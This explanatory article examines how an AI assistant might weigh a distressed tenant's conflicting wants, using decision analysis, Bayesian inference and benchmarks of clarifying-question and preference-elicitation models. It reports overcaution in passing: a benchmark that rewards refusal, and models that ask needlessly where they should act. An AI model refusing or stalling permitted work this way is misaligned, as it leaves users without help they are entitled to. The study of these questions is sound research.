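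To pass, a model had to reach the right decision for the right reason. When GPT-5.4-mini received all the stored facts, it passed 55.7% of the requests with a hidden conflict and 90.9% of those without one. When it received only the facts it needed, it passed 76.5% of the requests with a conflict and 98.0% of those without. So it missed many conflicts because it overlooked the relevant facts among the others, and it missed some even when it had only the relevant facts.

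Searching the store for facts that resembled the request lowered the pass rate on conflicts to between 34% and 40%, depending on the search method. The fact that creates a conflict often has little in common with the request. A search for "landlord" and "email" could easily miss a remark about a daughter settling at school. Kim and colleagues also tried having the model first list up to three ways the request might cause trouble, search for evidence of each, and then look at facts closely related to what it found. This raised the pass rate to 59.2%, slightly above the rate with the whole store.

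An assistant could do the same for the tenant by considering what an angry email to a landlord might put at risk and searching her earlier conversations for anything about her home. A model passes the test by refusing a request that conflicts with the user's circumstances. Refusing would go too far here, because the tenant may know about the conflict and still want the email sent, so the assistant only has to tell her what it found.

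## Asking which want comes first

Suppose the assistant has told the tenant that her email could make it harder to keep the flat. It still doesn't know whether she would give up the email or the flat. It could ask her in several ways, but the most informative questions are also the hardest to answer at one in the morning.

### Five forms of question

Her four wants make six pairs, so one way to judge a question is by how many of those pairs the answer would settle.

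| Form | Example for the tenant | What the answer settles | What she has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What matters most to you tonight?" | Up to three pairs, if she names one want and means it literally | Find her own words |
| Direct ranking | "Can you put these four in order?" | All six pairs | Keep four wants in mind and order them |
| Best and worst | "Which of these four matters most, and which least?" | Five pairs | Read four wants and pick two |
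| Pairwise choice | "Which matters more, staying in the flat or telling him what you think?" | One pair | Compare two wants |
| Trade-off question | "How much risk to the flat would you accept to send this?" | One pair, and how strongly she feels about it | Compare two wants and judge an amount |

An open question is the most likely of the five to bring up a want that isn't on the list yet. But if the tenant answers "I want him to pay for this", she has said what is on her mind without comparing it with anything.

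Asking her to rank all four wants gives the assistant the most information from a single reply, if she can do it. She would have to keep them all in mind while sorting them, which stress makes harder. Even Etkind and colleagues' older patients often struggled to pick one aim out of six. A tired person may rank them in any order just to finish, and the assistant couldn't tell that ranking from a considered one.

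Market researchers often use best-and-worst questions because people usually find it easier to pick the two ends of a list than to order the middle. If the tenant put the flat first and the deposit last, only the order of getting through the night and telling the landlord off would still be unknown. She might struggle to choose the least important, though, because someone about to lose both her home and her savings may not want to call either unimportant.

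Each pairwise choice is easy to answer, but finding which of her four wants matters most would take three choices, and ranking all four could take five. For the email, though, the assistant mainly needs to ask two questions: whether telling the landlord off matters more to her than the flat, and then whether it matters more than the deposit.

A trade-off question is meant to show how much more she cares about one want than another, which none of these other forms shows. It is also the hardest to word, because she can't say how much of one thing she would give up for another unless she knows how much of each is at stake.

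### Why the amounts matter

If someone asked the tenant "how important is money to you?", she couldn't give a clear answer, because she would have to guess whether the person meant losing €10 or €10,000. Decision analysts, who help people and organisations with complicated choices, avoid this problem with *swing weighting*, which Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards set out in a 1986 textbook. The analyst asks how much it would matter to go from the worst realistic outcome to the best one, rather than how important the subject is in general.

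The tenant's worst outcome is to lose the flat, lose her €1,500 deposit and never tell the landlord what she thinks. An analyst would ask which of the three she would fix first. Suppose she picks the flat. That change, called a swing, gets 100 points, and she scores the other two against it. She might give 40 points to getting the deposit back and 20 to telling him off. The analyst then divides each score by the total of 160 to get the weights.

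The value of any outcome is V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃, where each w is the weight on one want and each v scores the outcome on that want from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

Now suppose the landlord has already returned all but €150 of the deposit. If every euro is worth the same to her, the swing on the deposit is a tenth of what it was, so it gets 4 points instead of 40.

| Want | Points with €1,500 at stake | Weight | Points with €150 at stake | Weight |
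|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the flat | 100 | 0.625 | 100 | 0.806 |
| Save the deposit | 40 | 0.250 | 4 | 0.032 |
| Tell the landlord off | 20 | 0.125 | 20 | 0.161 |

Suppose the furious email would cost her whatever is left of the deposit, a civil one would save it, and neither would affect the flat. The order of two of her wants then depends on the amount at stake. The civil email is better by 0.250 to 0.125 if that amount is €1,500, but the furious one is better by 0.161 to 0.032 if it is €150, even though her feelings about money and about the landlord are the same in both cases.

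The formula assumes that the value of getting one want doesn't depend on what happens to the others, which may not be true here. If she loses the flat, she will need a deposit for the next one, so €1,500 would be worth more to her than if she stayed. People also tend to neglect the amounts at stake, even when they know them. In 1993 Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found that people adjusted their weights too little when the range of possible outcomes changed.

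Putting the tenant through the full procedure tonight would be cruel, since it starts by asking her to picture losing everything. But an assistant can follow its principle without scoring, by saying in each question what is at stake. "Would you give up €1,500 to send this?" is much easier to answer than the vague "Does the deposit matter more than telling him what you think?", though it makes the loss sound certain, and the assistant doesn't know that it is.

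### What practitioners ask

People whose work involves asking about priorities mostly avoid asking for numbers. WHO suggests that helpers ask a distressed person what they need to deal with now and what can wait. This is easier than ranking because the person can consider one problem at a time and put it in one of two groups. The tenant might say that they need to deal with getting through the night now and that the hearing can wait.

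Her answer would show what is urgent, not how she ranks her wants, but that may be enough to decide what to do with the email. If she says the email can wait until morning, the assistant can save the draft.

American clinicians developed *Patient Priorities Care* for older people with several long-term illnesses, whose treatments can interfere with each other. Tinetti, Costello and colleagues (2021), in *Outcome Goals and Health Care Preferences of Older Adults With Multiple Chronic Conditions*, describe its use with 163 patients. A trained staff member began by asking about values, because these tend to stay the same while goals change with a person's health and circumstances. The questions were ordinary, such as "When you have a good day, what happens?" The staff member then helped the patient turn those values into as many as three goals, specific enough for a doctor to act on, and asked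 what got in the way. Patients also said which treatments they found helpful and which were too much trouble. The whole process took 20 to 30 minutes.

About a quarter of the patients' 459 goals involved doing things with family or friends, such as having the children over for dinner. Only four patients gave a goal about managing their health or living longer. The facilitators may have encouraged answers like these by telling patients that a goal should be an activity that reflected what was important to them. Still, few of the answers would have come up if someone had asked the patients to rank their treatments.

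In the version that *Guiding Post-Hospital Recovery by 'What Matters'* (Ritchey, Solberg and colleagues, 2023) describes, the conversation ends with the "one thing", the symptom, problem or task that most gets in the way of the patient's goal. This is an obstacle to work on, and the patient can identify it without ranking any wants. For the tenant, the value might be her daughter's security, the goal staying near the school until the summer, and the "one thing" the eviction notice.

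Ritchey and colleagues tried this in a short-stay unit for veterans in Seattle, where 20 conversations averaged 40 minutes each. In the first ten, 22% of the facilitators' notes recorded goals that were specific, realistic and possible to act on. That rose to 66% after the team introduced a template and trained staff further. Facilitators listed psychological distress among the barriers. If trained staff with about 40 minutes found it hard to take distressed patients through the process, an assistant shouldn't try to fit all five steps into a chat with the tenant. It could still follow the same order and ask what she is trying to protect before asking how she wants to protect it.

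Doctors who talk to seriously ill patients about future care also start by asking about the person's life. *Core elements of serious illness conversations* (Baxter, Pusa and colleagues, 2023), a review of 64 articles on one widely used conversation guide, describes asking about priorities as asking what matters and then what matters most. It advises against asking about specific treatments early. If a patient says she wants to be at home with her dog, her doctor has a reason for or against many treatments, including ones nobody has considered yet.

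Ariadne Labs' *Serious Illness Conversation Guide* (2017) includes two questions that make patients weigh their priorities against each other. One is about which abilities are so critical that the patient can't imagine living without them. The other is about how much the patient would put up with for a chance of living longer if the illness got worse. The newer version keeps that question but replaces the one about critical abilities with one about activities that bring joy and meaning, which is a gentler way to ask what someone would hate to lose.

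The question about more time is incomplete by the standards of swing weighting, because a patient might go through a lot for two more years and very little for two more weeks. The vagueness is useful because it lets frightened people answer in their own terms, and doctors often can't promise a specific amount of time anyway. But a doctor who hears "I'd go through anything" needs to follow up with a concrete question. Baxter and colleagues collected descriptions of these conversations but did not test which wording gives the most accurate answers.

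The *Suicide Status Form* comes closest to a direct ranking by people in crisis. It is part of the Collaborative Assessment and Management of Suicidality (CAMS), a treatment framework developed by the psychologist David Jobes. In a randomised trial described in *The Collaborative Assessment and Management of Suicidality compared to enhanced treatment as usual*, hospital patients used the form to rate their psychological pain, stress, agitation, hopelessness and self-hate from 1 to 5. They wrote down what caused each one, then ranked the five from most to least important. They also listed their reasons for living and for dying. According to *The use of CAMS and DBT to effectively treat patients*, the patient and clinician then choose two problems that drive the patient to consider suicide and focus treatment on them.

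This procedure suggests that some people can rank five items even in a suicidal crisis. But they did so with a therapist sitting next to them, in a session that lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and after rating and describing each item. They were also ranking sources of suffering, which may differ from a ranking of wants. A man could name self-hate as his worst problem and still want, above all, to see his son. An assistant shouldn't use the form as a quick quiz for someone who is suicidal and alone.

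### How language models choose what to ask

Researchers have also tried to get language models to find out what people want. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, introduced *generative active task elicitation* (GATE), in which a model makes up its own questions as it goes along. They describe a good method as one that keeps a weighted sum as low as possible:

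α × effort for the person + β × mismatch between the model's choices and the person's own

α and β set how much each part counts. Someone idly choosing a film may not mind a few extra questions, but α should be large for the tenant, so a question is worth asking only if it improves the assistant's guess a lot.

In the experiments, GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes about which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what makes an email address valid. It asked open or yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for people to judge. The researchers then measured how well GPT-4 predicted each person's answers to new cases. Instead of being questioned, people in a comparison group wrote a paragraph about their preferences. In total, 388 people took part, in groups of about 20 to 30.

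Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs on all three subjects, although for the loaf of bread the difference could have been due to chance. People also found it less mentally demanding to answer yes or no, or to judge an example, than to write a paragraph. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". The general rules people state don't always match their choices, which is a reason to ask the tenant about the actual email rather than her principles.

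GPT-4 had no training in which questions were useful. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, trained a smaller model by letting it learn from its own best questions. They had one model play a user with a made-up background, while another, which knew the background, wrote an ideal answer to the user's request. The model in training asked up to three questions without seeing the background. It did this ten times for each request, and the researchers kept the conversation that made the ideal answer most probable:

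score = log p(ideal answer | request, questions and replies)

They then trained the model on the winning conversations and repeated the process. After two rounds, its answers beat the original model's in 72% of comparisons. The researchers had to train it on answers as well as questions, because otherwise it could lose the ability to answer and only ask questions. This scoring has a serious gap for the tenant, because it rewards questions that lead towards an answer somebody has already written, and nobody has written the right answer to her problem.

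#### Broad questions, then narrow ones

Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, taught a model to ask general questions before specific ones. They began with complete descriptions of people's taste in films and removed details one at a time, most specific first. Then they trained the model to reverse this process by asking at each step for the next missing detail. It learned to ask about genre and period early, directors later, and special effects near the end.

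When the model could ask each simulated user up to ten questions, training raised the overlap between the rebuilt and original descriptions from 0.40 to 0.68 on a common measure of matching text. The order of the questions resembles the one in Patient Priorities Care, but it works best when the person stays for most of them. A film fan who leaves after one question has told the model that he likes comedies, but if the tenant leaves after one broad question, she may have told the assistant that she cares about her family without making clear what it should do with the email.

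#### Using what other people want

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, use patterns across many people to get more from each answer. Someone who wants detailed explanations often wants worked examples too, so one reply gives evidence about both. Their system, CAPE, begins with a probability for each kind of user and updates it after every reply using Bayes' rule. It can then pick the question with the highest *information gain*:

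information gain = uncertainty about the user now − expected uncertainty after the reply

In one example, a simulated user firmly rejects a conversational tone. CAPE infers that he may like formality and next asks about formal definitions. A competing system trained with reinforcement learning continues with the same list of questions it would ask anyone.

Bose and colleagues scored each system on a scale where 0% meant a generic reply and 100% meant a reply written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. After five questions, CAPE averaged 80.8% and the rival system 68.5%. Assuming that everyone had average preferences, without asking anything, scored about 75.5% across the same four subjects. CAPE beat this baseline by only about five points, and the rival system scored about seven points below it.

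Those simulated users cared about things like tone and level of detail, where guessing from what most people want does little harm. Guessing this way is riskier for the tenant. A model might learn, correctly, that most parents of schoolchildren put their home first. It would then tend to assume the same of her, and could misjudge her as the doctors misjudged their breast cancer patients. Bose and colleagues also did not test people whose preferences were inconsistent or changing, as hers may well be.

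Another drawback of information gain is that it counts all uncertainty equally. Suppose the assistant thinks all 24 orderings of the tenant's wants are equally likely. Asking whether the flat matters more to her than telling the landlord off has two equally likely answers, so it yields one bit of information. Asking for her top want has four, so it yields two bits and scores higher. But half the time she would name the night or the deposit, and the assistant would know no more than before about whether the flat matters more than telling the landlord off, the comparison most relevant to the email.

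#### When people stop answering

An alternative is to value a question by how much the answer would improve what the assistant does next. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write this as

value of a question = expected result of the best action after the reply − expected result of the best action now

A question has no value on this measure if the assistant would do the same thing whatever the person answered. Asking the tenant tonight whether she cares more about sleep than the deposit probably has no value for this reason, even if her answer would reveal a lot about her.

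M R and colleagues applied the idea to image generation. They hid some of the details in descriptions of pictures and rewarded a model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. When the model could ask one question for each hidden detail, training raised the share it recovered from 28% to 78%. When it couldn't ask anything, training made almost no difference, so the model had become better at asking rather than at guessing.

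They then tested it with 76 people, who each tried to get the model to recreate pictures they could see. Participants could answer up to 15 questions per picture and stop whenever they liked. With the trained model, they answered 2.8 questions on average, compared with 4.9 with the untrained one, finished sooner, and got results that matched the pictures better. But after adjusting for other differences, each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer. Participants and the model also exchanged more words overall.

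The trained model's advantage was clear among people who answered three to five questions. Among those who answered one or none, it was not statistically significant on any measure. Training with impatient simulated users didn't clearly help with impatient users either.

### What works with one short question

The study by M R and colleagues comes closest to the tenant's situation, because its participants were real and could leave. But they answered while looking at a fixed picture, whereas the tenant may be working out what she wants as she types. None of these studies of question-asking models recruited people because they were distressed. If she will answer only one short question, most of the measured gains don't apply to her, because the model can't move from broad to narrow questions or adapt a later question to her answer. Longer questions may have been worth the extra reading for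 people describing a picture, but the tenant may not read to the end of one.

Valuing a question by what its answer would change still makes sense, because that value doesn't depend on how many questions come later. The evidence that yes-or-no questions take less effort is also useful, though it comes from calm volunteers. Swing weighting and the participant who accepted ".edu" are both reasons to ask a distressed person about a particular choice, with its stakes stated, instead of asking what she values in general.

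Assuming that it is worth asking her anything before sending, the assistant could finish the draft, tell her that the landlord might show it to a court, and ask:

> If this email made it harder to keep the flat, would you still want it to go tonight?

She needs to compare only two wants, and she can answer in one word. Either answer affects what the assistant does. If she says no, the assistant can save the draft. It won't know whether she means "not tonight" or "not if it risks the flat", but the email stays unsent either way. If she says yes, she has considered the flat and still wants to send the email, which the assistant couldn't have known from her first message.

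The wording "made it harder to keep the flat" is deliberately modest. A yes to "Would you give up the flat to send this?" would be clearer evidence of her priorities, because someone who accepts a certain loss should also accept a risk of it. But most people would say no, and a no from her wouldn't show whether she would accept the smaller risk that the email carries. The modest wording leaves her to guess how much harder it would be to keep the flat, so if the assistant has good reason to think the risk is large or small, it should say so before it asks.

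The question leans towards no because it mentions what the tenant might lose by sending the email but not what she might gain. Having the draft ready helps a little, because saying yes then takes no more effort than saying no. The assistant should also leave her daughter out of the question. Mentioning the daughter would probably get a quicker no, but the tenant might say no out of guilt, and the assistant would learn less about whether she still wants to send the email.

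## Working out an ordering from unreliable statements

Suppose the tenant doesn't answer the question about the flat and writes only "just send it". The assistant has three statements that bear on her priorities: her calm remark weeks ago that she couldn't move again, tonight's order to send the email, and the same order repeated. Two of the three favour telling the landlord off, but if people are less reliable about their priorities when they panic, each of tonight's orders should count for less than the calm remark. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a way to work out how much less.

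### The calculation

We can keep the arithmetic short by leaving out the night and the deposit and considering only two hypotheses, that keeping the flat matters most or that telling the landlord off does. A statement's reliability, r, is the probability that it points to the want that actually matters most. A statement in favour of the flat multiplies the odds that the flat matters most by r / (1 − r), and a statement in favour of telling the landlord off divides them by the same amount.

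These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how reliable such statements are. We start at even odds and give the calm remark a reliability of 0.9 and each panicked order 0.6.

- The calm remark multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, which makes them 9 to 1 for the flat.
- The first order divides them by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, which leaves 6 to 1.
- The second order divides them by 1.5 again, which leaves 4 to 1.

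Odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a probability of 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80 that the flat comes first. An assistant that ignored her state might treat all three statements as 0.75 reliable. Each would then change the odds by a factor of 3, giving odds of 3 / 3² = 1/3, or 1 to 3. The probability would be 0.25, so the same statements would lead to the opposite conclusion.

| Illustrative assumption | Odds for the flat | Probability that the flat comes first |
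|---|---|---|
| Calm 0.9, panicked 0.6 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| All three 0.75 | 1 to 3 | 0.25 |
| Calm 0.9, panicked 0.75 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Calm 0.9, panicked 0.6, both orders counted as one | 6 to 1 | 0.86 |
| Calm 0.7, panicked 0.6 | About 1 to 1 | 0.51 |

The result depends heavily on how much we assume panic reduces reliability. If the panicked orders are 0.75 reliable, the two together exactly cancel the calm remark. The studies of labour pain and hospital patients give some reason to discount what people say in distress, but they don't show whether 0.6 or 0.75 is closer to the truth.

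Counting the two orders separately assumes that the second adds new evidence. If the same burst of anger produced both, the second adds little, and counting them as one raises the probability to 0.86. The error grows with each repeated order. Six orders at 0.6, counted separately, would outweigh the calm remark (1.5⁶ is about 11), so the tenant could change the assistant's conclusion just by typing "send it" a few more times.

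The 0.9 may also be too high for the calm remark, because she made it before the eviction and wasn't comparing the flat with anything. At 0.7, the result is close to even odds. Starting at 3 to 1 because most parents would put their home first would raise the original 0.80 to 0.92, but the increase would come entirely from what other parents want.

A single reliability figure is also appropriate only if she is as likely to err in one direction as in the other, which is doubtful when she is angry. Say a furious tenant would demand the email 95% of the time if telling him off mattered most to her, and 80% of the time if keeping the flat did. Her demand then shifts the odds towards telling him off by a factor of only 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2. If she wrote in the same mood that she couldn't bear to lose the flat, the odds would shift towards the flat by a factor of 0.20 / 0.05, or 4, so one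 remark that goes against her mood can be stronger evidence than several that fit it.

### Learning from people who make mistakes

This way of reasoning comes from research on inferring what people want from what they do. The usual methods assume that people pick the best option apart from random slips:

probability of an action ∝ e^(α × expected value of the action)

When α is 0, the person chooses at random, and as α grows, they choose the best option more often. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, objected that people's mistakes are often systematic. Someone may smoke every day while wishing to quit, and if we assume that mistakes are only random, we will conclude that this person wants to smoke.

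Evans and colleagues simulated people who could have two systematic faults, false beliefs and inconsistent discounting of the future. Someone with the second fault might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. In one scenario, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in, because she didn't foresee that the donuts would tempt her once she was close. Beth has similar tastes but knows her weakness, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A tenant who had told the assistant in advance to make her wait until morning would be acting like Beth.

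Their program considers many possible people, each with their own preferences, beliefs, degree of impatience and tendency to slip. It works out how likely each would be to take the observed route, then applies Bayes' rule to all of these features at once:

P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person)

In a test with three outings, the simulated person ate at the donut shop twice and took the detour to the café once. The program still gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café. A version that allowed only for random slips inferred a preference for donuts and treated the detour as a slip. As with the tenant, the less frequent choice can be better evidence of what someone prefers if there is a good explanation for the others.

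To compare the program with human intuition, Evans and colleagues showed the same three outings to 50 people, and 54% thought the person preferred the café. With so few participants, that is indistinguishable from an even split. The result does suggest that people don't simply count choices, since a large majority would then have picked the donut shop.

A person's false beliefs can mislead an observer as much as temptation can. For example, someone who walks past a closed noodle shop may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was shut. Similarly, the tenant may believe that a landlord can't show a private email to a court. If so, she doesn't think sending it puts the flat at risk, and her instruction to send it is weak evidence of how she ranks the flat. An instruction she gives after learning about the risk is much better evidence.

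Applying the method to words instead of actions takes one more step. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) describes a flight-booking assistant that treats each request as evidence of how much the user cares about features such as price and carrier, and updates its estimate over several bookings. The calculation for the tenant estimates the strength of two wants in the same way, but gives her statements less weight because she is distressed.

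### Why behaviour can't separate wants from errors

Evans and colleagues had to decide beforehand which faults their simulated people could have. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that nobody can avoid making some decision of this kind. They describe a person with two parts. The reward function, R, represents what the person wants. The planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, which is the result of applying the planner to the wants:

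π = p(R)

Any behaviour is compatible with any set of wants, given a suitable planner, meaning a way of turning wants into actions. One such planner ignores the wants and produces that behaviour regardless. The tenant's order to send the email could therefore come from a woman who wants revenge and acts on it, one who wants the flat but has lost her temper, or one who adores her landlord but does the opposite of what would serve her wants.

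Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't help to identify what they want. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate an explanation. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest by this measure, such as that a person wants nothing at all, or wants exactly what they do. Reversing every want in any sensible explanation, and reversing the planner to match, also gives an explanation that predicts the same behaviour and is about as simple.

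More data doesn't help either, since the proof already assumes an observer who can predict everything the person will do. Asking her what matters most isn't enough on its own, because her answers are also behaviour, which that observer can already predict.

In the tenant example, changing the reliabilities from 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.1 and 0.4 would mean that she usually says the opposite of what she wants. The chance of her making these three statements is 0.09 with either set of reliabilities, so both sets fit her words equally well. But the probability that the flat comes first is 0.80 with the original set and 0.20 with the reversed one. Only an assumption from outside the conversation, that people usually mean what they say, rules out the reversed set.

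Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative assumptions*. People must share many of them, since they often agree about when someone is acting against their own wishes. For the tenant, the useful assumptions are that her statements are right more often than wrong and that she is more reliable when calm.

It also helps to know how a person reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she matches his bet. She may want his money and expect to win because the odds favor her hand, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect him to win because he seems confident. Her move is the same in both cases, but her reasoning would show which outcome she wanted. The assistant can ask the tenant why she wants the email to go tonight, though it then has to assume that the reasons she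 gives are her real ones.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies how people weigh one type of mistake against another when they repeatedly choose between two options under uncertainty. In this narrow setting, and under stated conditions, an observer can work out their exact trade-off even if they decide imperfectly. This is easier when the decisions are more uncertain, because a close call shows more about someone's priorities than an obvious one. But the method relies on watching many decisions, and the tenant has given three statements.

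The theorem matters in practice, even though nobody would seriously suppose that the tenant adores her landlord. She may want revenge or may have lost her temper. Both explanations are sensible, and which one we infer can depend on whether we assume her reliability when panicked is 0.6 or 0.75. Estimating that figure by comparing people's panicked statements with their later, calm answers would treat the calm answers as the true ones, which is a judgement about whose ordering should count. Such judgements also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

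### Whether language models weigh evidence well

A language model assistant normally reads the conversation and replies without doing any of this arithmetic, so the practical question is whether its replies change with the evidence roughly as they should.

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models could work out how much a simulated traveller cared about price, duration, stops and departure time from the flights the traveller chose. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the traveller had chosen. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly kept improving throughout. Most of the models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, which are now old, hardly improved after the first round. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason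 like Bayesians*, models without special training often fall back on a simple rule, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

Qiu and colleagues also asked the models to rate each of the traveller's preferences from 1 to 5, then used a fixed procedure to turn those ratings into a recommendation. This generally worked better than asking the models for a recommendation directly. An assistant could similarly have the model judge which want each of the tenant's statements supports and how upset she seems, and leave the multiplication to ordinary software.

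Qiu and colleagues then trained smaller models to imitate the Bayesian program's guesses, including its wrong ones. The trained models made the same choice as the program about 80% of the time. In a follow-up, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found that one such model agreed with the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for a model trained on the correct answers. They also replaced some of the travellers' choices with random ones. One random choice made no significant difference, but with three, both models agreed with the program significantly less often. Random choices don't all point the same way, so they are a milder form of unreliability than the tenant's anger, which pushes every message towards the email.

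*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to her situation, because its simulated patients distort what they report in a consistent direction. Some exaggerate their symptoms, some play them down, and some insist on a diagnosis they found themselves, while others report accurately. The model had to judge how urgent each case was, and "worst pain ever" means different things from different patients. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models put a probability of about 0.80 on the patient's true reporting style, but they didn't reliably use this when judging urgency. Writing the inferred style into the prompt reduced the errors of several models. The seven models were open-weight systems from older families, so current assistants may do better.

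The same two steps apply to the tenant, since her messages aren't labelled as panicked. Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that she is panicking tonight, and that otherwise she is as reliable as when calm. Her two orders then have a probability of 0.45 if telling him off comes first and 0.13 if the flat does. The odds on the flat become 9 × 0.13 / 0.45 = 2.6 to 1, and the probability that it comes first falls from 0.80 to 0.72. A model that recognised her panic but still gave her orders full weight would repeat the mistake that Samanta and colleagues observed.

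### Choosing what to give up

For *AWARE-US*, Kurmaz (2026) created about 120 requests from invented car buyers whose requirements no car in the database could meet. A buyer might want a recent car with low fuel consumption, a particular size and a low price. Each buyer had hidden weights for how much each requirement mattered, and a written personality that hinted at these weights. The model questioned a simulated buyer, then had to drop the requirement with the lowest weight and recommend a car.

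Kurmaz compared three ways to judge importance. In *local weighting*, the model scores each requirement separately, using only the answer to a question about it. In *global weighting*, it reads the whole conversation at the end and divides a total weight of 1 among the requirements. In *pairwise ranking*, it takes the requirements two at a time, judges which one the buyer would rather keep, and combines these judgments into an order. A comparison system looked for a change that would produce a match, without considering what the buyer cared about.

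The most revealing cases are the 40 in which dropping any one of four requirements would have produced a match, because only the buyer's priorities could show which one to drop. A random guess would be right 25% of the time.

| Method, without training | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local weighting | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| Global weighting | 40% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Pairwise ranking | 12.5% | 10% | 2.5% |
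| Any change that works | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Pairwise ranking did worse than guessing partly because the models lost some of the buyer's requirements. With Qwen3-8B, the system found a match without dropping any requirements in 30% of these cases, which could happen only if it had failed to record some of what the buyer wanted.

Kurmaz also trained Qwen3-8B on part of the benchmark and tested it on 25 other requests. Global weighting dropped the right requirement in 56% of cases and local weighting in 52%, a difference of one request. Local weighting recommended the right car more often, in 48% of cases against 36%. The models are small and the test is very small, so the methods could easily rank differently with better models or more requests.

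Local weighting takes a want's importance from the language of a single answer, so it could easily favour whichever want the tenant expressed most forcefully in her distress. Global weighting at least considers all her statements together. But neither method adjusts for the state the person was in when they spoke, and the simulated buyers were never upset.

### Finding the statement that matters

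The calculation for the tenant also assumes that the assistant has found the calm remark and knows it is relevant. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CUPID* with 756 histories of conversations between an assistant and a simulated user whose preferences depended on the situation. One user, a researcher, wants classical methods emphasised in papers written with Dr Chen and computational ones in papers written with Dr Park. The researcher reveals these preferences only gradually, through complaints about earlier drafts. After reading eight past conversations, a model had to infer which preference applied to a new request that did not state it.

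Kim and colleagues broke each preference into separate points and scored the answers on *precision*, the share of the model's points that were correct, and *recall*, the share of the user's real points that the model found. The best of the ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 49.1% on precision and 64.6% on recall. All ten date from early 2025 or before and are well behind the best models now available, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current assistant can do. The pattern of errors is still informative.

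Much of the difficulty was in choosing which conversations to rely on. When the models saw only the relevant ones, their scores rose by roughly 20 to 30 points. Kim and colleagues inspected 50 of the worst answers from DeepSeek-R1, and in 86% of them the model had taken a preference from the wrong context. Models also did better when the relevant conversations came last. They generally scored higher on users who had changed their minds than on users who hadn't, apparently because the newer preference appeared near the end. An assistant with the same tendency would favour the tenant's latest orders, whether or not they were reliable.

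Short summaries of past conversations helped the weaker models but gave the stronger ones little or no benefit, possibly because the summaries left out details. A memory note that mentions only the daughter's school would also leave out details.

Even a correctly identified preference may not apply tonight. *PairPref* (2026) tests this with pairs of cases in which the user makes the same request and has the same preference, but should have that preference acted on in only one. The tenant may want to stay in the flat as much as ever, but if a court has already ordered her out, that is no reason to hold back the email.

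## Acting, asking again or holding back

The last calculation gave a probability of 0.80 that the tenant would rather keep the flat than tell the landlord off. That leaves a one in five chance that the assistant is wrong about her, and she has just ignored the question that might have settled it. But the assistant can still act without knowing which want matters more to her if the same step would be right either way.

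### Act, ask or relax

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, turn this idea into a rule. For each ordering the person might have, list the actions that would be acceptable under it. If some action is on every list, take it:

A(ordering 1) ∩ A(ordering 2) ∩ … ≠ ∅ → act

If each possible reading of the person's priorities allows some action, but no action suits every reading, the helper should ask the question that decides between them. If no action can meet the request's fixed requirements, learning more about preferences won't help, so the helper should propose the smallest permitted change to the requirements, which Li and colleagues call relaxing. For example, a group choosing an apartment may not have said whether they care more about light or quiet. If the same apartment is best either way, nobody needs to ask them. If no apartment fits both their budget and their commute,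 one of those limits has to change.

The tenant's conversation contains a decision of each kind.

| Decision | If the flat comes first | If telling him off comes first | What the rule recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a draft now | Acceptable | Acceptable | Act |
| Send it tonight | Not acceptable | Needed, if it can't wait | Ask |
| Stay in the flat after a final court order | Impossible | Impossible | Relax, perhaps by looking for another flat near the school |

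To test models on the rule, Li and colleagues built 4,320 puzzles about sharing out objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching people into stable pairs. The puzzles came in pairs that looked alike, but the model should act in one and ask or relax in the other. In the puzzles about preferences, for example, a missing comparison left two possible orderings. A program worked out the correct decision for each puzzle.

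GPT-6 Astra chose correctly on 92.57% of the puzzles. Of its 321 errors, 303 came on puzzles where it should have acted. Half the puzzles were of that kind, so it got 14% of those wrong and less than 1% of the rest. Claude 5 Sonnet had the same weakness, with 468 of its 551 errors on puzzles where it should have acted. Both models were better at noticing missing information than at recognizing when it didn't matter.

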